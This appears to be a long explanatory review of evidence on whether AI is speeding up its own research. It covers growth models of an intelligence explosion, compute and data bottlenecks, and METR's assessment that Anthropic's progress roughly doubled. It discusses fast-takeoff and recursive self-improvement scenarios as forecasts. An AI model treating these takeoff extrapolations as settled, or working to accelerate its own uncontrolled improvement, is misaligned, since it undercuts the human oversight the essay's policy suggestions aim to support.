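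If every doubling had taken 11 days like the first, there would have been 32. In this central case, the rapid progress comes from the eightfold speedup at the start, and the loop has slowed progress by the end of the year. Larger values of *r* or more distant limits would make the loop contribute much more. Across all their simulations, Davidson and Houlden found about a 60% chance of more than three years' worth of AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth. Both figures assume that AI has already automated all of AI research and that people do not slow it down.

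### Is the loop strong enough yet?

People still do much of the research, so *r* alone cannot show whether AI progress has become self-sustaining. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published a test that does not require full automation. It multiplies three elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%:

(efficiency's response to research effort) × (research effort's response to AI capability) × (AI capability's response to efficiency) > 1

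More research makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to the research effort. The product measures the combined effect of one pass through this loop. If it is above 1, the acceleration is self-sustaining.

Cunningham and colleagues used a value of 1 for the first elasticity. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have staff numbers and the supply of AI chips. Each doubling of research effort has therefore brought roughly one doubling of efficiency.

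They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from different benchmarks into one score. Doubling the compute used to train a model adds about 4.5 points to its score, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double the research effort, which means about 15% more effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research about 15% more productive.

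No study has measured this response directly, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold rise.

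Even 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains, and faster engineers do not speed up research in proportion, because research also needs compute. But an average over 16 points does not show whether the gain per point has risen recently. If staff had become only 1.3 times as productive over the first eight points, a fourfold rise overall would have required gains of about 15% per point over the last eight.

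Some evidence suggests the response is rising. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. AI is also taking up more of the research budget. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

AI labour's share of research spending matters because a better AI adds little to research at a company that hardly uses AI. Cunningham and colleagues suggest multiplying this share by the value of one more index point, measured in extra copies of the same AI. Older estimates imply that a point is worth 15% to 30% more copies. At 30%, the loop would reach the threshold once AI labour made up slightly more than half of research spending, but at 15% it would fall just short even if AI labour made up all of it. Nobody outside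 the companies knows the actual share, and the estimates of a point's value combine two studies of older models.

The 15% threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency has improved tenfold a year if improvements made after the main training run are included. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, so a response of 9% would be enough. Another estimate, of 1.5-fold a year for small models, would raise the threshold to about 42%. The calibration is therefore weak evidence that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, and it cannot show that the threshold is far away.

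Chalmers recognized that even a self-sustaining loop might improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities needed to find better algorithms from the broad ones needed for most economic work. Algorithms could improve faster and faster while AI improved much more slowly at work that is hard to check or has little training data.

### How short can a round get?

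If *r* is above 1, the standard model has a vertical asymptote, a date by which efficiency would become infinite. If the first doubling takes six months, that date arrives after about 90 months when *r* is 1.2 and about 25 months when *r* is 3. Ord shows that these dates depend on a mathematical detail, the assumption that growth varies with a fixed power of *A*.

Suppose instead that *A* grows at a rate proportional to *A* × log *A*. This could happen if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as their number grew, because they learned from one another. *A* would outgrow every exponential but remain finite on every date. In smooth models like these, only a narrow range of growth rates lies between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity at a finite date.

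Real improvement comes in rounds, which makes the zone much wider. An AI has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can contribute anything. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If each round takes six months, only ten rounds fit into five years. Suppose the first round doubles the AI's ability and the factor then squares each round, to 4, then 16, then 256. After five years, the AI's ability will have risen by a factor with 308 digits. That is absurdly large but still finite, and it will be finite on every later date too.

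Growth in this example has no vertical asymptote, even though the doubling time shrinks towards zero, from six months to three and then to a month and a half. Each generation takes the same amount of time, and infinite growth would require infinitely many generations.

Ord proves that growth has a vertical asymptote only if it meets two conditions:

- The generation times add up to a finite total. Rounds of 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, halving for ever, add up to 24 months. Rounds of 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, where the *n*th takes 12/*n* months, have no finite total.
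- The gains add up to more than any finite amount.

An AI can reach infinite ability in a finite time even with small gains if its rounds of improvement shorten fast enough, but large gains cannot make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. An AI whose successive gains were 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on would need 620 rounds to double its ability. If those rounds took 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, it would still reach infinite ability within two years.

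Training and testing a new model takes time. Davidson and Houlden tried a version of their simulation in which training time halves whenever the pace of progress doubles, with the company giving up some of its software gains to shorten training. The chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changed. But that version lets training runs keep getting shorter for as long as progress speeds up, and Ord expects them to reach a minimum length.

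Ord thinks other kinds of improvement also take a minimum amount of time. Redesigning a scaffold can take seconds, developing a better way to train a model takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chipmaking technology could take decades. The quickest improvements affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so their gains would probably run out unless the parts that take longer to improve also got better.

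If there is a minimum generation time and each round improves AI by a constant percentage, Ord expects growth to go through four phases:

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI does more and more of the work. Rounds get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. Rounds reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
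4. AI approaches some upper limit, and growth levels off.

A minimum generation time rules out infinite growth, but not a fast takeoff. Suppose each generation doubles an AI's ability, the first takes six months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. In the first year or so, ability rises fourfold. Generations reach the minimum length after about 50 months, and ability then rises about 4,000-fold a year until it nears a limit. With a three-month minimum, it would rise 16-fold a year. Ord adds that AI research could become dangerously fast even if the growth curve kept the same shape, since a steady tenfold speedup would bring a decade of human-paced progress every year.

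A measure of AI capability can also reach infinity without AI becoming infinitely capable. Ord's example is the average time a system works before making a mistake. If its reliability on some set of tasks rises to 100%, this time becomes infinite, but the system may still fail at harder tasks.

These results limit what measurements like the one by Cunningham and colleagues can show. A response above the threshold shows that the loop is accelerating at that moment, but the loop's strength can change. For example, if AI is speeding up one part of training, and the chips already run that part at 50% of their maximum efficiency, its efficiency can at most double, and the acceleration will end unless AI starts to improve other parts. A loop below the threshold today could also pass it later. Ord therefore recommends tracking how the loop's strength changes and how far generation times can fall,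 and suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their current generation times.

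## Could shortages of compute, data or easy improvements stop the loop?

A company that ran a million copies of a good AI researcher would get less than a million times as much research, because the copies would have to share chips. Each copy would soon have an idea to test, and testing an idea about AI usually means training a model. If the company had enough chips for a thousand experiments at once, most of the copies would have to wait. They could spend the time working out which experiments are worth running, but nobody knows how far that would make up for the shortage of chips.

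### Can thinking replace experiments?

Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, like gas and electricity for heating a house. They call them complements if each is of little use without the other, like left and right shoes. Researchers and experiments might be substitutes or complements. With plenty of time, a researcher might think an idea through well enough to settle it with one small test, or might still need the same large training run as everyone else.

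A number called the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input replaces another. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Suppose that research depends equally on labour, *L*, and experimental compute, *E*, and that both start at 1. The standard formula is

research effort = (½ × *E*^ρ + ½ × *L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 1, research effort is the square root of *E* × *L*. The table shows what happens if labour rises while experimental compute stays at 1.

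| σ | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With a million times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 1,000 times |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3 times | about 250,000 times |

With σ at 0.5, research is like a project that spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting for experiments, so even instant thinking would only double its speed. The three cases differ little with ten times as much labour, but they differ more than 100,000-fold with a million times as much. Davidson and Houlden calculated that 900 times as much labour would make research about 15 times faster, using a σ of 1. With a σ of 0.5, the same increase would make research at most twice as fast.

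*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out how σ affects the chance of an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, a shortage of compute does not stop the loop, and progress accelerates as long as the returns to research, *r*, are above 1. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and progress could keep accelerating only if each improvement made the next one much easier to find. In that case a fixed team of human researchers could also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

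Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how AI companies responded to changes in prices. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute can replace researchers, companies should have bought so much more of it that wages became a smaller share of their research spending. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek. For every 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute, research compute per employee rose by about 2.58%. That figure is their estimate of σ, and it means compute and labour appear to be strong substitutes.

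They then changed one assumption, to reflect that researchers may need experiments close in size to the leading models. Those models have grown so quickly that one such experiment now costs more, even though each calculation costs less. The price of such an experiment has risen faster than wages, yet companies have spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that researchers cannot replace experiments. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

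The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio in a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this means that the number of large experiments each company could run never changed. The first version's result also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When they calculated them differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line.

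The assumed ratio also looks very different from an estimate by Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, basic research and artificial training data, among other things. A wrong ratio would not affect the result if the ratio had stayed constant, because the method uses only changes over time, but there is little evidence about earlier years.

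The 90% figure shows that OpenAI valued experiments highly, but it isn't enough to estimate σ. A company would spend heavily on experiments if nothing could replace them, but also if they could replace researchers at a lower cost. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both. A better but more expensive test would randomly vary how much staff and compute each team gets.

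### Improvements that need large training runs

A fixed stock of chips might also limit how much better algorithms can help. A widely used estimate is that they made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which ideas were responsible. They took a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute it needed to perform equally well. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the changes they tested made training only 7.9 times more efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

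Much of the missing progress appeared when Gundlach and colleagues trained models of different sizes. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the amount of compute that developers typically used for a notable model in 2023, and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to the Transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a better division of compute between larger models and more data contributed a factor of 3.7. Everything else they included contributed a factor of only about 2.6.

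Efficiency can appear to rise every year without any new ideas. As companies train larger models, a modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while its advantage over a simpler Transformer stays the same. Most of this apparent progress would stop if training runs stopped growing.

Small experiments can also mislead. An idea that barely helps a small model, or even makes it worse, might be very valuable in a large one. An AI that saved compute by testing all its ideas on small models could discard an improvement as important as the Transformer.

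Forethought, the research group where Davidson works, uses earlier figures from the same study to estimate the effect on the pace of progress in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but would have doubled about every 13 months if training runs had stayed at a fixed small size. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), also from Forethought, accepts that such a slowdown would halve *r* and could well prevent an explosion driven by software alone. That would cut Davidson and Houlden's median from 1.2 to 0.6. But they had already lowered their estimate from 3 to 1.7 because researchers would no longer be getting larger hardware, so halving the median would probably count some of the same effect twice.

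Past discoveries may also be a poor guide to what researchers would find on a fixed stock of chips. Companies expected to train ever larger models, so they had reason to look for ideas that work best at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an AI with fixed compute would have reason to look for better ways to use small training runs, as some university researchers already do. If an explosion started with much more compute than researchers have today, the AI might also find ideas that are useless at today's scale.

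The figures for 2023 are also uncertain because they depend on a very long extrapolation from experiments whose largest Transformer had only 29 million weights. Gundlach and colleagues did not test improvements in data, and their study covers only the period before companies began training models to reason at length.

### Could AI run out of useful data?

Better data may explain much of the progress that people credit to better algorithms, as the researcher Beren Millidge has argued. In an experiment that the Dwarkesh Podcast published in September 2026, Patel and Han combined model designs from different years with public datasets from different years and trained a small model on each combination. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times more efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs.

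Most of the datasets were selected from the same huge collection of web pages, and there is a limit to how much filtering can improve a fixed collection. Patel and Han also warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Automated researchers might still speed up this work by testing many selections to see which produces the best model.

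The harder problem is getting data about skills that people rarely write down. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the news site Transformer, quotes Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy group GovAI. Reed argues that AI research depends on many skills that people learn through experience, such as judging which experiments to run or coordinating dozens of projects. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and described their work aloud, he would expect recording to take months before training could begin, and the first attempt to fail. Delays like this could lengthen a takeoff by several years.

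Companies increasingly train AI on tasks instead of recorded data. In reinforcement learning, an AI attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. If AI can write its own tasks and check the results, it can produce as much practice as its chips allow. Mathematics and programming suit this approach because checking an answer is often easier than finding it.

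Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds such tasks for leading AI developers. He says the work still depends heavily on scarce human experts, and he told Transformer that trying to produce tasks too quickly means "you'll just produce slop".

In reply to the data objection, Forethought argues that the loop doesn't need ever more data, because more efficient software reaches the same ability with less compute and less data. It adds that AI companies can watch AI work on their research, see where it fails and write tasks to correct the weakness.

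Forethought expects two difficulties. Today's developers can improve their data by copying the best human work, but an AI that is better than every human expert will have no better examples to copy. It will have to create them, perhaps by thinking about each problem for much longer than usual. AI will also lose some of its advantage when it invents new methods. It understands the Transformer well partly because people have written millions of explanations of it and programs that use it, and a newly invented design would have none.

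According to Forethought, these obstacles slow progress without preventing it from accelerating. Suppose that successive improvements would have taken 10, 8 and 6 months. If lack of data makes each take 50% longer, they take 15, 12 and 9 months, so progress still accelerates. This argument assumes that the percentage delay stays roughly the same at every step. If good data became harder to create as AI moved further beyond human experts, the third improvement might take as long as the first. Even a constant percentage delay matters, because a takeoff that would have taken ten months would take fifteen.

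Forethought would be surprised if data shortages made the intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. But it accepts that they could significantly delay the point at which AI takes over AI research, because there is much less data on research judgement than on programming.

### When the easy improvements are gone

In April 2026, Cunningham and Shetty, in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compared AI agents to robots that pick apples quickly but can reach only the lower branches. Suppose that 100 improvements to a training program remain undiscovered and an agent can find 60 of them. For each $1,000 spent, the agent finds half of those it has not yet found, so it finds 30, then 15, then 7.5, and its total never passes 60. A human team finds only 20% of the remaining improvements for each $1,000, but it can find any of the 100. After $3,000 has been spent on each, the agent has found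 about 53 improvements and the team about 49. After $4,000 each, the team is ahead by about 59 to 56.

In general, the share of improvements that remain is

*k* × e^−(*H* + *A*) + (1 − *k*) × e^−*H*

Here *k* is the share of improvements the agent can reach, and *H* and *A* are how much humans and the agent search. More searching by the agent shrinks only the first term, so a company does best to use the cheap agent first and then switch to people. A second copy of the agent adds little, because it can reach only the improvements that the first copy has already found or soon will.

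In two real projects, the individual improvements made by AI systems were small. When Karpathy left an agent to improve a small language model's training program for two days, it tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the training time by about 11%. Most of the changes it kept adjusted existing settings. In a public contest to train a similar model as quickly as possible, participants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Muon, a new method invented by people, reduced the time by 21% in one step, while two changes from AI systems saved about 1% each.

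Cunningham and colleagues also cite a July 2026 study of this contest by METR, an organization that evaluates AI. Human labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Agents found their first gains much more cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending.

A more capable model can find improvements that the previous one couldn't, so each new model should bring another burst of improvements. The loop sustains itself only if, without human help, each generation of AI improves the next by more than the previous generation improved it. That depends on how many improvements are just slightly too hard for the current model to find. If there are many, a slightly better model can find enough of them to make its successor better still, but otherwise people have to find the next one.

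Cunningham and Shetty's model leaves out the important possibility that one discovery can make others possible, as Muon did by giving later researchers a new method to refine. It also leaves out the help that AI gives to human researchers. Their examples come from early 2026, when agents were probably less capable than the models that later beat experts on TasteVal. The evidence is good reason to doubt that many copies of one model can keep improving it, but we can infer little from it about how far a series of better models could go.

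### Fast progress in only some areas

Even if AI accelerates one part of its own development, the other parts may limit overall progress. Suppose training a model takes 100 days, half on a part that AI can improve and half on a part that it cannot. When AI doubles the efficiency of the first part, training takes 75 days. Another doubling brings it to 62.5 days and a third to about 56. The three doublings, each in turn, make the whole process 33%, 20% and 11% faster. If they took six, five and four months, progress on the first part would be speeding up while overall progress was slowing down.

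Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most with work that takes little compute to test, such as making a finished model run faster or getting better answers out of it. New network designs are harder, because a proper test may require a large training run. A spurt in one part of AI development can look like the start of an explosion if people measure only that part. It could also become a longer acceleration if AI learned to improve the slow part before gains in the fast part ran out.

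AI's abilities may divide in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in the narrow abilities that AI research needs than in broad abilities. AI could improve much faster at software, mathematics and games than at messier work. Reed (2026) similarly argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research would not be enough for superintelligence.

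Forethought replies that a learning method can transfer to new tasks even when the skills it produces do not. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the AlphaZero method can master either game. The Transformer, designed for text, also works for images, sound and robots. So an AI that excelled only at AI research might invent a method for learning other jobs from very few examples. If 1,000 people in one occupation recorded their work for four months, the AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from.

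This argument is plausible for work on computers, where developers can test a new learning method on thousands of tasks. It is weaker for work in which mistakes are dangerous or results take months to appear. Developers of self-driving cars have trained their systems in simulation for years, but safety and practical problems on real roads still limit how quickly those systems improve. An AI that far surpassed humans in AI research but not in most other work would meet only a narrow definition of a fast takeoff, although it could make discoveries that let it surpass them in the other work too.

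### Ways round the limits

More efficient algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. If an AI halves the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, its company can run twice as many experiments with models of that quality. But this doesn't help if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the leading model. As Whitfill and Wu note, the company will use the same improvement to train a better leading model, and the experiments will have to grow with it.

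Researchers can get around a shortage of compute by learning to predict the results of large experiments from small ones. If tests at a thousandth of full size are reliable enough, a company can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-size test. An AI that made better predictions could use even smaller tests. This approach works less well for the kind of improvement that Gundlach and colleagues found, whose value is hard to see until a model is large.

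A company can also get more from its chips by choosing experiments well. If Claude Opus 5.5 were as efficient on the largest experiments as it was on TasteVal's single-chip tasks, using it in place of human experts would have the same effect as more than doubling the company's chips for experiments.

The remaining way round the limit is to get more chips, and AI could help with this too, though more slowly. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops, in which AI improves its own software, designs better chips, or builds more chips with the help of robots. The table gives the paper's rough estimates, which leave out regulation and other human obstacles. The third column shows the chance that progress would accelerate if AI fully automated the work in that loop, without help from the other two.

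| Loop | Main delay | Chance of acceleration | Possible increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a leading model | 50% | a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | 65% | a millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 100,000-fold |

The two slower loops, hardware research and chip production, are more likely to accelerate than the software loop because their returns seem better. In the past, each doubling of research on computer hardware produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. In chip production, twice as many robots could build twice as many factories and robots, so even a slight improvement in each generation of robots would make growth accelerate. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 90% for all three loops together.

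Companies can buy more chips before AI takes over any of this work. Better AI attracts customers and investors, who pay for more compute, which makes the next AI better. This is already happening. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. But one company cannot keep growing indefinitely by outbidding others. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Speeding that up would be hard, because companies' investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

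Davidson and colleagues find several outcomes fairly plausible. Software progress might never accelerate by itself, so growth would start at about the pace of the early 2020s and speed up only as AI improved the chip industry too. Software progress might instead surge, making AI roughly a thousand times more efficient, and then slow down until better chips arrived. Or the surge might go far enough for AI to also find much faster ways to design and manufacture chips. They consider a takeoff within days very unlikely because compute is limited and training a new model takes months. A takeoff within a year is easier to imagine, but a new chip factory takes years to build, so nearly all of the gains would have to come from better software and from chips that existing factories could make.

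## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

Growth models describe what a feedback loop could do, but its current strength has to be measured. AI companies have the best data, such as the scores of unreleased models, but publish little of it. On 5 November 2026, METR, which evaluates AI, published an assessment of Anthropic based on unusually deep access to the company's internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the speedup came from AI.

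### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse data. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not try the unreleased models or ask to.

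The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared Anthropic's rate of progress on the index since October 2025 with its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. The recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends a good deal on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR analysed the benchmarks in other ways, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR suggested that the figure fell because Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had about doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

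Much of the evidence comes from models that the public cannot use. METR learned when each of these became available to most of Anthropic's employees, so it could place them on the same timeline as the released models. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could be explained by a single jump in progress, with Claude Mythos Preview, and an otherwise unchanged pace. The newer internal models do not fit that explanation.

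METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. On that estimate, if Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI's help. METR thought other factors had probably influenced the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025, but it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

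Nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check the 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Even with the redacted evidence, the answer was not obvious, because much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

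An earlier episode shows why private evidence matters. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of that time posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

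### Could the index be misleading?

When Claude Mythos Preview scored unusually well in spring 2026, sceptics suggested explanations that had little to do with AI speeding up research. Mythos seemed to belong to a new tier of models, larger than Anthropic's Opus models. If the jump came from using far more compute on one training run, later models might return to the old trend. Anthropic might also have concentrated on the benchmarks in its own index, which would raise its scores there by more than its models had improved.

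METR's findings considerably weaken the first explanation. The later internal models continued at the faster pace, and METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause after seeing the data.

The second explanation is harder to dismiss. METR suggests that Anthropic tunes its models less than other companies do, which would count against this explanation, but that is only one of two interpretations of the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated. The best models already score close to the maximum, so the tests measure little of the newest model's improvement.

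Even an accurate index would cover only tasks with clear answers. Kirgis and colleagues found in July that agents that did all the engineering for two research projects still produced papers that reviewers rejected. A company could therefore double its rate of progress on the index while improving more slowly at the open-ended work that matters most for AI research.

Most expectations had been lower. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. The people behind the finding therefore did not set out to confirm that an explosion was near.

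### From a doubling to a tenfold uplift

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimated that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, researchers are working about ten times faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches this figure in three steps.

The first step separates software from training compute. A model's ability depends on both, but training compute did not grow faster than before, so faster improvement in software must account for the whole acceleration. If software and compute had each supplied half of the earlier progress, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total while compute kept its old pace. If software had supplied two-thirds, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for some uncertainty.

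Next, Cotra separates the contribution of research labour from that of experimental compute. If the two matter equally and compute stays on its previous trend, the pace of software progress rises only with the square root of labour. Making progress two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, companies kept progress steady by hiring more people and buying more chips. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the number of people still grows at about the old rate. AI's help must therefore keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months the uplift needs to be higher than at the start, perhaps around ten.

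A tenfold uplift in this sense is worth much more than ten times as many staff, because it is like giving every researcher ten days to think, write and talk for each day that passes in the outside world. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speedup by hiring any number of people.

The estimate is very sensitive to METR's figure. METR would not have been surprised if overall progress had sped up by a factor of as little as 1.3 or as much as 3. If software supplied half of the earlier progress, software progress would now be 1.6 times as fast in the first case and 5 times as fast in the second. Squaring these gives a labour uplift of about 2.6 or 25, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

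Cotra finds some support in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who say that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. But self-reports of this kind are unreliable. In a 2025 METR experiment, open-source programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report by Anthropic and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. There is no good reason to trust the twelvefold estimate, though there is also no reason to expect the same error from Anthropic's staff, who have far more practice with AI than the programmers in the experiment did and use much better tools.

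Cotra extrapolates from a tenfold uplift. Better AI should speed researchers up further, which should bring better AI sooner, and so on. If the acceleration compounds in this way, what Cotra calls a "naive" extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That result depends entirely on the compounding, and a single measurement of a doubled pace cannot show that the pace will double again.

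### What is eight times as much code worth?

Another way to estimate the uplift is to count what researchers produce. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its contributors merged about eight times as much finished code per day into the shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. The multiple was 2.5 at the end of 2025 and 5.8 in early 2026. AI now writes most of this code.

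Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out in July what an eightfold increase in code would mean for research. Researchers also read, think, plan experiments and talk to one another. Suppose that they used to spend half their time on code, that AI helps with nothing else, and that the value of their work is

research value = code^½ × other work^½

If code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, research value rises by the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times.

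That formula makes an assumption about how easily code can replace other work. If code can't replace it, researchers should respond to faster coding by spending less time on coding and more on whatever work limits their progress, but if it can, they should spend nearly all their time coding. The table applies Kwa's model to three values of the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily code replaces other work. In each case, researchers would produce eight times as much code.

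| σ between code and other work | Speed of coding, per hour | Share of time spent coding | Research value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

The estimate in the last column hardly changes with σ. When code is of little use by itself, researchers produce eight times as much code only if coding has become extremely fast, which frees a lot of their time for other things. The estimate does depend on the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be.

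The increase in code may well be worth less. In METR's 2025 experiment, the central estimate was that programmers wrote 1.83 times as many lines for comparable tasks when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has become longer to the same degree, the real increase is 4.4-fold, and research value has risen about 2.1-fold. But the 1.83 figure comes from only ten programmers using much older models. Kwa also doubts that longer code explains most of the recent rise, since AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code when the increase was 2.5-fold.

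People also write code they would not have bothered with before, such as small tools that save a few minutes. Some do it because coding with AI is fun. Nate Rush, who commented on Kwa's draft, suggested that if AI's code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 2.5-fold. By the same formula, research would then be worth only about 1.6 times as much.

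Kwa's own best guess was an uplift of about 2.5, but others at METR disagreed. The model leaves out any help that AI gives with reading, planning or choosing experiments, so the true figure could be higher. Still, 2.5 is far below eight, and further below the tenfold uplift that Cotra inferred four months later. AI improved between the two estimates, but perhaps not by enough to explain all of the difference.

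### How much of the credit belongs to chips?

Part of the difference might come from experimental compute. Cotra assumes that it grew at its old rate, which means that researchers had to supply all of the extra progress. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that Anthropic had a strong incentive to increase experimental compute. Researchers who can write code faster have more ideas ready to test, which makes each chip available for experiments more valuable.

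Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

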